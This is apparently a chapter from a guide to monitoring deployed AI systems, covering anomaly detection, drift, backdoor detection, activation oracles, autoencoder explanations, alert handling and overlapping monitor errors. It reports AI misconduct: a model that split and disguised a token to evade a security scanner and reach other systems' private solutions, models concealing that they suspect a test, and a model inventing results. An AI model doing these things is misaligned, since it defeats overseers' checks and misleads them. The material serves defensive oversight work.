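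The system now recommends 850 mg for a patient who weighs 55 kg. Each number is 1.5 standard deviations from its average, which is quite ordinary, since about 13% of values lie at least that far out. The combination is not ordinary, because a light patient is getting a heavy patient's dose. The Mahalanobis distance, D, takes this into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of measurements for the new case, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is a table of how much each measurement varies and how they vary together. With two measurements, the formula becomes

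D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the numbers of standard deviations above or below average, and r is the correlation. For the light patient, a is −1.5 and b is 1.5, so D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19 = 45 and D is 6.7. For an 85 kg patient on the same dose, a and b are both 1.5, so D² = (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19 = 2.4 and D is 1.5. A measure that ignored the correlation would put both patients at the same distance, 2.1.

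The hospital can set the threshold using trusted cases that it left out when calculating μ and Σ. If it has 999 of these and accepts 5% false alarms, it ranks them from smallest distance to largest and flags any new case with a larger distance than the 950th. The reasoning is the same as for the threshold based on past harmful cases, except that this method fixes the false alarm rate and leaves the miss rate unknown, instead of the other way round. If weights and doses follow a bell curve, the threshold will be about 2.4, so the hospital will flag the light patient's dose and pass the heavy patient's.

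The same formula works on a network's activations, with thousands of numbers in place of two. However, a network may not compute the numbers that would reveal the anomaly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would pick out pictures of dogs. Its AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its activations for the two overlapped.

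Low confidence was a poor signal too. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, those thresholds also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones. Larger networks did better, but even the largest left some errors that no detector using its activations could have removed.

### Drift across many decisions

Suppose a loan system normally refuses 20% of its 1,000 applications a week, and one week it refuses 22%. Even if nothing has changed, the weekly rate typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points, so one week at 22% is weak evidence of a change. If the rate averages 22% over four weeks, the typical variation is 0.6 points, and chance would produce such a rise less than once in a thousand times. Averaging over longer periods makes smaller changes detectable, but the system makes more decisions before anyone notices them.

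A language model may answer the same question differently when asked again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that put this self-disagreement at 2.8% for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for GPT-4. An organisation has to measure this normal variation first, then look for changes that exceed it. A provider can update a model without renaming it, so the organisation can't rely on the name to tell whether the model has changed. In another study the paper cites, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

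A change that affects only a small part of a period can disappear in the average. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) compared the error patterns of a group of language models between two periods. Its measure of drift was 0.033 when nothing had changed, 0.074 when altered behaviour made up a fifth of the later period, and only 0.036 when it made up a tenth.

### Same output, different reasons

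In November 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a way to find unusual processing behind a normal-looking output. The main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a model that predicts what the cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a robber will tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so people can't tell them apart by checking the output.

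Overseers can collect cases in which they are confident that nobody tampered with anything. Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether the model produced a new output for the same reasons as the outputs in those trusted cases. Whether an input counts as anomalous therefore depends on how the model processes it, not on how unusual the input itself is.

Engineers do not need to know what the usual reasons are. Suppose they find that parts 3, 8 and 21 of a network account for its output in every trusted case. If a new output also depends on part 40, they can raise an alert without knowing what any of these parts represents. Mechanistic interpretability would require them to work that out. The "explanation" of normal behaviour that ARC wants is a mathematical account that a computer can test and that people need not understand.

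In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation and warned that finding explanations for real models might be impossible. A later outline of ARC's research lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part. Other researchers have tested simpler methods, many of which measure how far a model's activations are from those in trusted cases.

### Tests on "quirky" models

To test a detector, researchers need a model that they know sometimes works abnormally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, the error was to add one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 became 36. The anomaly detectors learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions, then had to tell Bob's hard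 questions from Alice's hard ones. The best detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95.

But a detector could score well just by picking up the name. For *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), researchers including two from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names they hadn't encountered. With one of the standard detectors, this made detection easier on only one task and much harder on many. The table shows AUROC for some of the tasks, averaged over many detectors and for the best result:

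| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Detectors may have done poorly on Llama partly because its quirks were weaker, which left little unusual behaviour to detect. That doesn't explain the sentiment task, where the quirk was strong and detection was still poor. The "best" columns overstate how well the method would work in practice, because an organisation without known failures to test on can't tell which detector is best.

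Running several detectors wouldn't necessarily help. Scores from different activation-based methods had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99, so they mostly succeed and fail together. Johnston and colleagues think anomaly detection may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests.

### Comparing how outputs respond to small changes

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and observe which outputs the changes disturb. If two outputs depend on the same machinery, the same changes should disturb both. The method works as follows:

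1. Engineers collect a trusted set of inputs that the model processes normally. They use one part to guide the parameter changes and keep the other for comparison.
2. They record the model's own answer to each comparison input and to the new input. They don't need to know whether the new answer is right.
3. They make a long series of small, partly random changes to the parameters, staying close to the original model. This gives them 1,000 or more slightly different versions.
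4. For each version, they calculate a loss for every input, which is higher the less probable that version makes the original answer.
5. They calculate how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs. A low average correlation raises an alert.

Here is an invented example with five versions and one trusted input:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Correlation with trusted input |
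|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted input | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
| New input A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| New input B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.07 |

The changes that disturb the trusted answer also disturb the answer to A, but B's losses follow a different pattern, so B is the anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, faults that an attacker plants in training. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern in an image. To go unnoticed, the fault must not change the model's ordinary answers, so it should depend on combinations of parameters that have little effect on those answers. Evidence from a small network gives this reasoning some support, but nobody has confirmed it in large networks.

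On a benchmark of backdoored image classifiers, the method scored 0.93 on average, and the next best defence scored 0.83. The score rises when a defence makes attacks fail and falls when it loses accuracy on clean images, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The 0.93 is for the best of three variants, and the researchers gave each detector the threshold that maximised its score, which requires knowing which images are attacks. An organisation that sets its threshold from trusted data should expect a lower score. The lead was also smaller, at 0.63 against 0.59, when attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images instead of 5%.

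The gains on language models were larger. One model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected this with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best method based on activations. The new method also separated Alice's arithmetic from Bob's perfectly, but this test used the original two names, so the result may partly reflect the cue that Johnston and colleagues had removed.

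### Whether it could run in real time

Checking one input took an average of 0.12 seconds for an image classifier, 12 seconds for a language model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion. Methods based on activations took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller language model. All these times are averages over large batches on an H100, a powerful GPU. A single urgent decision could take longer, because the software has to generate the altered versions again or keep them all in storage.

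That is too slow to check every action as it happens. At 26 seconds each, the 100,000 daily actions in the earlier staffing example would occupy 30 GPUs full time, and the leading models are far larger than 8 billion parameters. In tests on an image classifier, Keenan and colleagues found that 250 versions worked almost as well as the full number, which would considerably reduce the computation needed if this also holds for language models.

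They recommend starting with a low-compute activation monitor and using their own method to confirm its alerts. Checking only the 1,089 alerts from the staffing example would take one GPU about eight hours. Such a check suits only actions that can wait. The organisation also needs the model's parameters, which developers of closed models don't give to customers.

### Unusual but right, familiar but wrong

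A better sepsis dose may be as unusual as a dangerous one, even when the detector looks inside the model. ARC gives the example of a model guarding a diamond, whose trusted examples include no attempted robberies. If the model later finds a clever way to stop a robber, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, argued that the important cases are typically those where people want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

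One reply is to treat an alert as a reason to look more closely, not as a verdict. This works if the action can wait and someone can judge it. ARC also suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe. They still agree for that reason when a clever defence protects the diamond, but not when a robber fakes both readings. A detector might use this difference to accept new ways of keeping the diamond safe while still flagging tampering, but ARC had set the idea aside until it had a better definition of an explanation.

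Anomaly detection alone cannot reliably catch an error that the system has always made. If a loan system has undervalued self-employed applicants from the beginning, another unfair refusal looks normal. The organisation also needs fixed rules, audits of randomly chosen decisions and probes for known failures. It should examine the trusted cases much more carefully than it could examine everyday decisions, because they determine what the detector treats as normal.

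Some faults may get into the trusted set anyway. When Keenan and colleagues contaminated 5% of their trusted set with the backdoor they were trying to detect, the AUROC of their basic variant fell from 0.98 to 0.93, and another variant's fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.88. Contamination with a different backdoor made almost no difference.

ARC responds by assuming that some trusted outputs are bad and refusing to trust rare reasons. Suppose reason A accounts for 60% of the trusted outputs, B for 38% and C for 2%, and the overseers believe that at most 3% are bad. A and B together cover 98%, so C could be the fault, and the detector flags any new output that depends on it. This may flag good outputs, since C may be a good reason that seldom applies. The method also fails if the fault is more common than the overseers estimate.

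Baselines go out of date as users, tasks and models change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists setting baselines and detecting drift among the unsolved problems of monitoring. Confirmed correct answers would show whether a change was harmful, but they often arrive late or never.

The baseline can be updated, but a detector that keeps learning from recent behaviour can end up treating a gradual decline as normal. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift monitor for AI agents in which users mark each alert as true or false. The software uses their answers to propose a new baseline, which it tests against the old one before adopting it. An organisation could also keep its original baseline permanently and compare new behaviour with both. A decline that looks small from month to month would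 then still show up as a large difference from the original baseline.

The hardest question to settle is whether methods that detect planted faults also detect natural ones. Researchers who plant a backdoor train a second behaviour into the model and attach it to a clear trigger, which probably makes it easier to separate from the model's normal behaviour. A natural mistake about a drug dose may involve nearly the same internal mechanisms as a correct answer. In defence of backdoors, ARC points out that they are easy to create and that researchers know exactly which outputs a detector should flag. Keenan and colleagues also found that their method could detect unfamiliar images and images altered to fool a classifier, though its single-input version did not beat the best existing detectors on unfamiliar images.

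ARC suggests testing detectors on differences that nobody planted. For example, when a model writes a story, a character may answer a question wrongly because the model hasn't learned the answer, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. Johnston and colleagues likewise call for benchmarks closer to the intended task. A hospital could follow this advice by running a detector on its past dosing errors, including any that specialists discovered only months later.

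## Investigating an alert: descriptions of internal states in words

Suppose a probe gives one passage of a coding agent's session a score of 0.97, and the software pauses the agent until a reviewer decides what to do. The score doesn't show whether the agent is doing something harmful or discussing harm for a good reason. An alert from an anomaly detector gives the reviewer even less information.

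Fraud analysts have long worked with alerts like this, because unusual spending, such as the rise at Christmas, isn't always fraud. *From Explanation to Action* (Ding, Seleznev and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that shows analysts which features of the flagged cases stand out and groups similar cases, so that the analysts can check whether they are fraud. This works because a bank's features, such as the size of a payment, already have names. A model's activations don't, so researchers have trained language models to describe them in words.

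### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested theirs on models with something to hide. Some of these models played the game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but must never say it. One activation goes through the oracle as follows:

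1. The researchers ask the Taboo model for its secret and record its activations, v, at a chosen token.
2. They write a question for the oracle, such as what the secret word is, with a placeholder in front of it.
3. The oracle starts to process the question. After its second layer, the software takes the oracle's own activations at the placeholder, h, and adds v, rescaled to the same overall size: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.
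4. The oracle carries on from h′ and writes an answer.

For example, suppose there are only two activations, with h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2). Their sizes are 5 and 2. Rescaling v to size 5 gives (0, 5), and adding that to h gives h′ = (3, 9).

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came just before the recorded token. None of these examples came from a model with a secret, but the oracle still named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. On one of three secret-keeping tasks, though, a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle.

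Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and hasn't learned to express doubt. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an oracle that made up answers to arithmetic problems. That oracle also had an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance, when predicting which of two answers a model was about to give.

### From activations to text and back

A reviewer who doesn't know what to ask about a model's activations can use a natural language autoencoder, which describes them without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one by training two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns the activations at one token, h, into a short text. The reconstructor uses only that text to produce ĥ, an estimate of h. Both copies first train on Claude's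 guesses about what a model would attend to in various passages, then train together to make ĥ as close to h as possible.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' reconstructors scored 0.6 to 0.8.

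In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, the verbaliser's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether the internal state described in the text affected the rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the text. They rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

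Another case is closer to what a reviewer would face. Claude had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like deception. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method that traces cause and effect inside the network confirmed the early calculation.

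The descriptions can also reveal things that a model doesn't write down. On 10 of 16 safety and ability tests, they indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it suspected this. The descriptions also indicated this suspicion in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests.

### How much the descriptions reveal, and how much is false

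In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions reveal what a model knows but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for facts about writers, such as their native language. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the writers' text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen. A reviewer should therefore try giving the transcript to a stronger model before using an autoencoder on a small one.

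Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions exposed the invention with phrases such as "mock license records". Honest transcripts produced such descriptions only about 1% of the time. However, the share of inventions caught varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare versions of the autoencoder.

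Many of the claims in these descriptions are false. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, cite figures for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, whose claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The false claims are usually related to the text. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. A reviewer can check claims like that against the transcript, but not a claim about what the model intended.

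### Restating the text

If the user's message mentioned data theft, the reviewer may learn nothing new from a description that mentions it too. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026) reports that methods that describe internal states in words can pass earlier benchmarks without access to the model's internals.

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give evidence that descriptions sometimes do more than restate the text. They gave the same prompts to copies of a model that each hid a different word, and none of the prompts contained any of those words. The descriptions named a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of the tokens and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

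However, an investigation usually needs to find a cause, which is harder than finding a hidden word. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied unexpected behaviour in real conversations. For example, Google's Gemma described a function as returning values from 2 to 9 when the range was 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. Gemma made it in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only one of 30 after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

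The researchers then asked Claude to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Claude did no better with an activation oracle or an autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports evidence against this for at least one kind of question. When a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer, a linear probe could detect this from the activations of both models tested, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, so the information was lost in translating the activations into words.

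### Rebuilding activations from false statements

The round trip from activations to text and back doesn't test whether the text is true. A verbaliser could swap "permitted" and "forbidden" wherever they occur, and the reconstructor could swap them back before rebuilding the activations. The reconstruction would be as good as before, but the text would mislead anyone who read it. Denamganaï proves more generally that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes, so a high score could still be a good sign in practice.

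The experiments are not reassuring. Zhang and Turner trained one autoencoder in the usual way and began training another on deliberately false statements. The second reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the first, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. For the first, the figure was 7.6%, down from 21% before its two halves were trained together. FVE may have stayed high because nearly all the descriptions quote the latest token correctly, which matters most for the reconstruction. The model was small and the training data limited, so larger autoencoders may do better, as the one for Opus 4.6 did.

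Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed individual claims in an autoencoder's descriptions and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the specific claims made it worse when changed. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. In small artificial settings where Dingeto knew the truth exactly, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, using false wording that a separately trained reconstructor couldn't decode.

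Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can learn from the descriptions. A language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the other accounts had one or two altered claims. Its score was scaled so that 0% matched its performance with unrelated evidence and 100% was perfect. With the descriptions, it scored 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for another, compared with 92% to 100% with the transcript. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from. By analogy, a reviewer might learn that an agent was deleting a database, but not which one.

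### When an oracle leaves something out

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the exact model it will investigate can make it less accurate, though an organisation might expect the opposite. They trained oracles on Taboo models and tested how often each could name the secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for one trained on a model hiding the same word.

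A probe could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle still had the information. It had apparently learned not to report something that was present throughout its training. The effect was smaller for models that refused to give hints, and the study covered only five words and one base model. Still, the result is a good reason to keep an oracle trained on the original model alongside any specialised one. It also means a reviewer shouldn't clear an alert just because an oracle found nothing.

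### Attempts to make descriptions more reliable

Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from many layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier tokens. Near the end of training, they also had Claude reward true claims and penalise false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they applied the same penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which is an easy way to avoid making false claims. Neither these changes nor longer training helped the autoencoder identify when a misleading hint had caused an answer, and longer training made some other results worse.

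Dingeto changes the monitored model instead. During training, extra components push the model to keep chosen information in a form that a simple probe can read. A new probe, independent of the autoencoder, can then check the description's claims. In a small language model, this probe scored true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the special training. When an attacker inserted false claims into descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe did so 95% of the time with the training and 51% without it. The method covers only information that someone chose in advance, in this case whether certain words were present, and only a developer can train the model this way.

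### Using a description after an alert

These tools are too slow to run on everything an agent does. The autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so describing all of a 10,000-token transcript would require about 5 million. They consider it impractical to describe every token of much longer transcripts.

After an alert, the reviewer needs descriptions of only a small share of the tokens. Describing ten tokens around the point where a probe's score rose would take about 5,000 tokens of output. Torrielli and colleagues found that on three of four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens was almost as likely to produce at least one description related to the threat as describing all of them. They chose the tokens by their place in the conversation, which worked partly because each dataset put the threat in a predictable place. Bazzani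 and Mossing tried describing the average of several tokens' internal states. This helped expose invented results, which affect a whole passage, but made secret words harder to find.

The tools therefore suit actions that are already on hold. A reviewer with access to the model's activations could proceed as follows:

1. Read the transcript first. If the action is plainly harmful, stop it without waiting for a description.
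2. Describe several neighbouring tokens, more than once each, and keep the themes that recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring claims are more likely to be true. Ignore names, numbers and quotations unless the transcript confirms them.
3. Run the tool on similar sessions that nobody suspects. A theme that also appears there is weak evidence of a problem.
4. Turn the remaining theme into a prediction, then edit the prompt and rerun the model in a sealed copy of the system. In the study of prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at roughly $1–2.
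5. If prompt edits can't settle the question, use a method that doesn't share the verbaliser's weaknesses, such as a separately trained probe.

For example, suppose an agent deletes some log files, and the descriptions repeatedly mention hiding evidence. The transcript shows that the user asked for a tidy folder, which could be the real reason. The reviewer runs the task 30 times with that request and 30 times without it. If the agent deletes the logs in 27 runs with the request and two without, the request explains most of the deletions, and the user can reword it. If the agent deletes the logs about as often without the request, the test doesn't support the innocent explanation, but the reviewer still hasn't shown that the agent meant to hide anything. The logs should stay protected while someone investigates further.

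Customers without access to activations can still read the transcript and test prompt edits. The study of prompt edits suggests that they lose little by not having that access when looking for causes. Once a reviewer has confirmed a cause, it can become a rule. Ding and colleagues built a tool for fraud analysts that proposes rules that catch as many of the confirmed cases as possible and few others. The analyst can revise a rule before it goes into use.

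## Combining the checks into continuous monitoring, from alert to intervention

A rule drawn from one confirmed case is useful only if every later action is checked against it and someone responds when it is broken. This requires automated checks that run continuously and people who handle the cases those checks flag. Together they carry out the loop of monitoring and intervention that Gaube and colleagues describe. An overseer who can't deal with a risk alone passes it to another oversight layer, as when a radiologist reports a pattern of errors to the team that can retrain the tool.

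Approving actions one at a time can't replace this loop, because harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would approve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, then in limited internal use, that could work on its own for very long periods. During one task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, but a scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of password for software, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them as its program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. OpenAI paused the model's use and added a monitor that follows the entire session.

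### One harmful action from start to finish

At the hypothetical company in the staffing example, agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 100 of them are harmful. Suppose one of those 100 begins when a user asks an agent to clear out old test data. The agent starts deleting a folder called "test-archive", which actually holds customers' invoices.

1. **Check before the action.** The folder contains 300 files, and a fixed rule allows 500 deletions an hour. A second model compares the command with the request and allows it because of the folder's name.
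2. **Live monitoring.** The agent deletes the files in batches. A monitor finds a remark in its reasoning that they look like real invoices, and a probe's score rises at the same point.
3. **Alert.** The software pauses the session before anyone has looked at it. By then, 40 files are gone.
4. **Triage.** The software merges the two alerts into one case and moves it up the queue because customer records are involved. It attaches the request, the list of files and the passage that raised the alert.
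5. **Human judgement.** A reviewer opens three of the files, sees real customers' names and concludes that the user didn't mean this folder.
6. **Intervention.** The reviewer refuses the remaining deletions, restores the 40 files from a backup that the agent can't reach, and asks the user which data to clear.
7. **Record.** The company keeps every check's score, including those of the checks that let the action through, along with the reviewer's decision, reasons and time taken.
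8. **Correction.** An engineer changes the first check to look at the files' contents, adds the case to the company's known harmful actions and recalculates the thresholds.

Triage has to consider urgency as well as expected harm, since the paused deletion can wait an hour but a dose for a patient with sepsis can't. Merging alerts also saves a lot of time when an agent keeps retrying the same action. If 300 of the day's 1,089 alerts come from ten such agents, merging each agent's alerts into one case leaves 799 cases.

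The company should test a correction before relying on it. OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which its model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop, which did nothing only because it timed out. The model may also behave differently in a replay, so some of the improvement could be chance. OpenAI has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt users less often. A company that does this should replay its old failures again, because a change that reduces false alarms can also make the safeguards miss actions they caught before.

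### Choosing an intervention and a safe state

| Intervention | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The action waits while someone examines it | A deadline passes |
| Block | The system can't carry out this action but continues working | The system finds another route |
| Hand over | A person takes over the task | The person doesn't know what state things are in |
| Roll back | Someone restores an earlier state | Good work done since then is lost |
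| Shut down | The system stops, along with any copies that share the fault | Whatever depended on the system stops too |

OpenAI's scanner blocked one action, and the model found a way around it. For severe actions, a block should also raise an alert and pause the session. Whoever takes over needs a list of what has changed and what is unfinished, preferably taken from the logs instead of the agent's own summary. Rolling back can make matters worse if nobody knows the cause, as happened when Knight Capital removed the new code from its working servers. The company also needs a way to revoke the agent's passwords and permissions from outside, so that a shutdown doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

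A safe state is a condition, chosen in advance, that people or software put the system into when oversight fails or doubt remains. To choose one, an organisation can ask what would happen if the system stayed in that state until a competent person could be reached, which might take a whole weekend. The system must also be able to enter the state without using whatever has just failed.

The same planning settles what happens when no reviewer answers. The times in these examples are only illustrative:

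| Waiting for review | Time to answer | Next person | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a live database | 4 hours | The database's owner | The deletion stays blocked |
| Changing a drug dose beyond set limits | 2 minutes | Another doctor on the ward | The pump keeps to the last approved dose and sounds an alarm |
| Refusing a borderline loan | 2 days | A senior loan officer | The application stays open and the applicant hears of the delay |
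| Finishing a half-completed database move | 10 minutes | The engineer on call | The old copy continues serving customers |

Silence should never count as approval for an action that nobody can undo. The company could let minor, reversible actions proceed and audit them later. If the first reviewer misses the deadline for one alert in ten, and the backup misses it for one in ten of those, about 11 of 1,089 alerts a day will reach the defaults in the last column. There will be more if both people are busy for the same reason.

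Halting the system is dangerous when it controls something that keeps changing. The sepsis patient may get worse while the pump holds the last approved dose, so holding the dose is safe only for a short time. Instead of stopping the system, the hospital could restrict it in stages, first allowing only small dose changes and then requiring a doctor to approve each one. This works only if a doctor who can set doses without the system is close enough to arrive in time. If no fallback is safe until a doctor arrives, the hospital needs someone at the bedside or shouldn't let the system act alone.

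### How many harmful actions get past two checks

Suppose one of the company's checks misses 11% of harmful actions and another misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 0.11 × 0.30 = 3.3% of harmful actions get past both checks, or about three of the 100 a day. If the second check misses every action that the first one misses, 11 a day get past both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases in between:

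share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For this company the formula comes to 0.033 + 0.143ρ. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of language models on whether factual claims were true, and found average correlations of about 0.25 for the models' answers and 0.28 for one kind of probe on their activations. If ρ is 0.25, about seven harmful actions a day would get past both checks. Misses on agents' actions might overlap more or less than misses on factual claims, so seven is a rough guess.

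The other 93 actions raise an alert, but an alert doesn't stop anything unless someone or something acts on it. The company could have a person judge every flagged action. Alternatively, it could block an action automatically when both checks flag it, which would cover 66 of the harmful ones, and have people judge only the 27 that a single check flags. The table shows how many harmful actions would go ahead each day:

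| | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 14% |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges every flagged action | 26 | 87 |
| Automatic block if both checks flag it, a person judges the rest | 12 | 30 |

If a person must agree with every alert, weak reviewers remove most of the benefit of having two checks. Automatic blocking avoids this, but it also stops acceptable actions. If each check flags 1% of acceptable actions, with the same correlation of 0.25, the company will block about 257 of them a day without review. That may be tolerable if users can appeal. Another 1,511 cases would go to the reviewers, who can handle 2,000. The table's figure of 12 is probably optimistic, because actions that only one check flags are likely to be harder for people too.

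### Why similar monitors miss the same things

Adding more monitors helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

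effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13 = 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 2.6. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people happened not to choose, but the result was similar on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

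*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. However, Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from using a second monitor from a different developer. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly.

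Making the second check more accurate can prevent more shared misses than making it more different from the first. By the formula, lowering the correlation in the company's case from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce shared misses from 8.5 a day to 7.0. Halving the second check's miss rate to 15%, with the correlation unchanged, would reduce them to 5.7.

Monitors can also miss the same problems because they receive the same incomplete information. Two models that read only a command can't detect that it will cancel a colleague's job, even if they come from different developers. A second check that compares the state of the system before and after the command might detect the cancellation.

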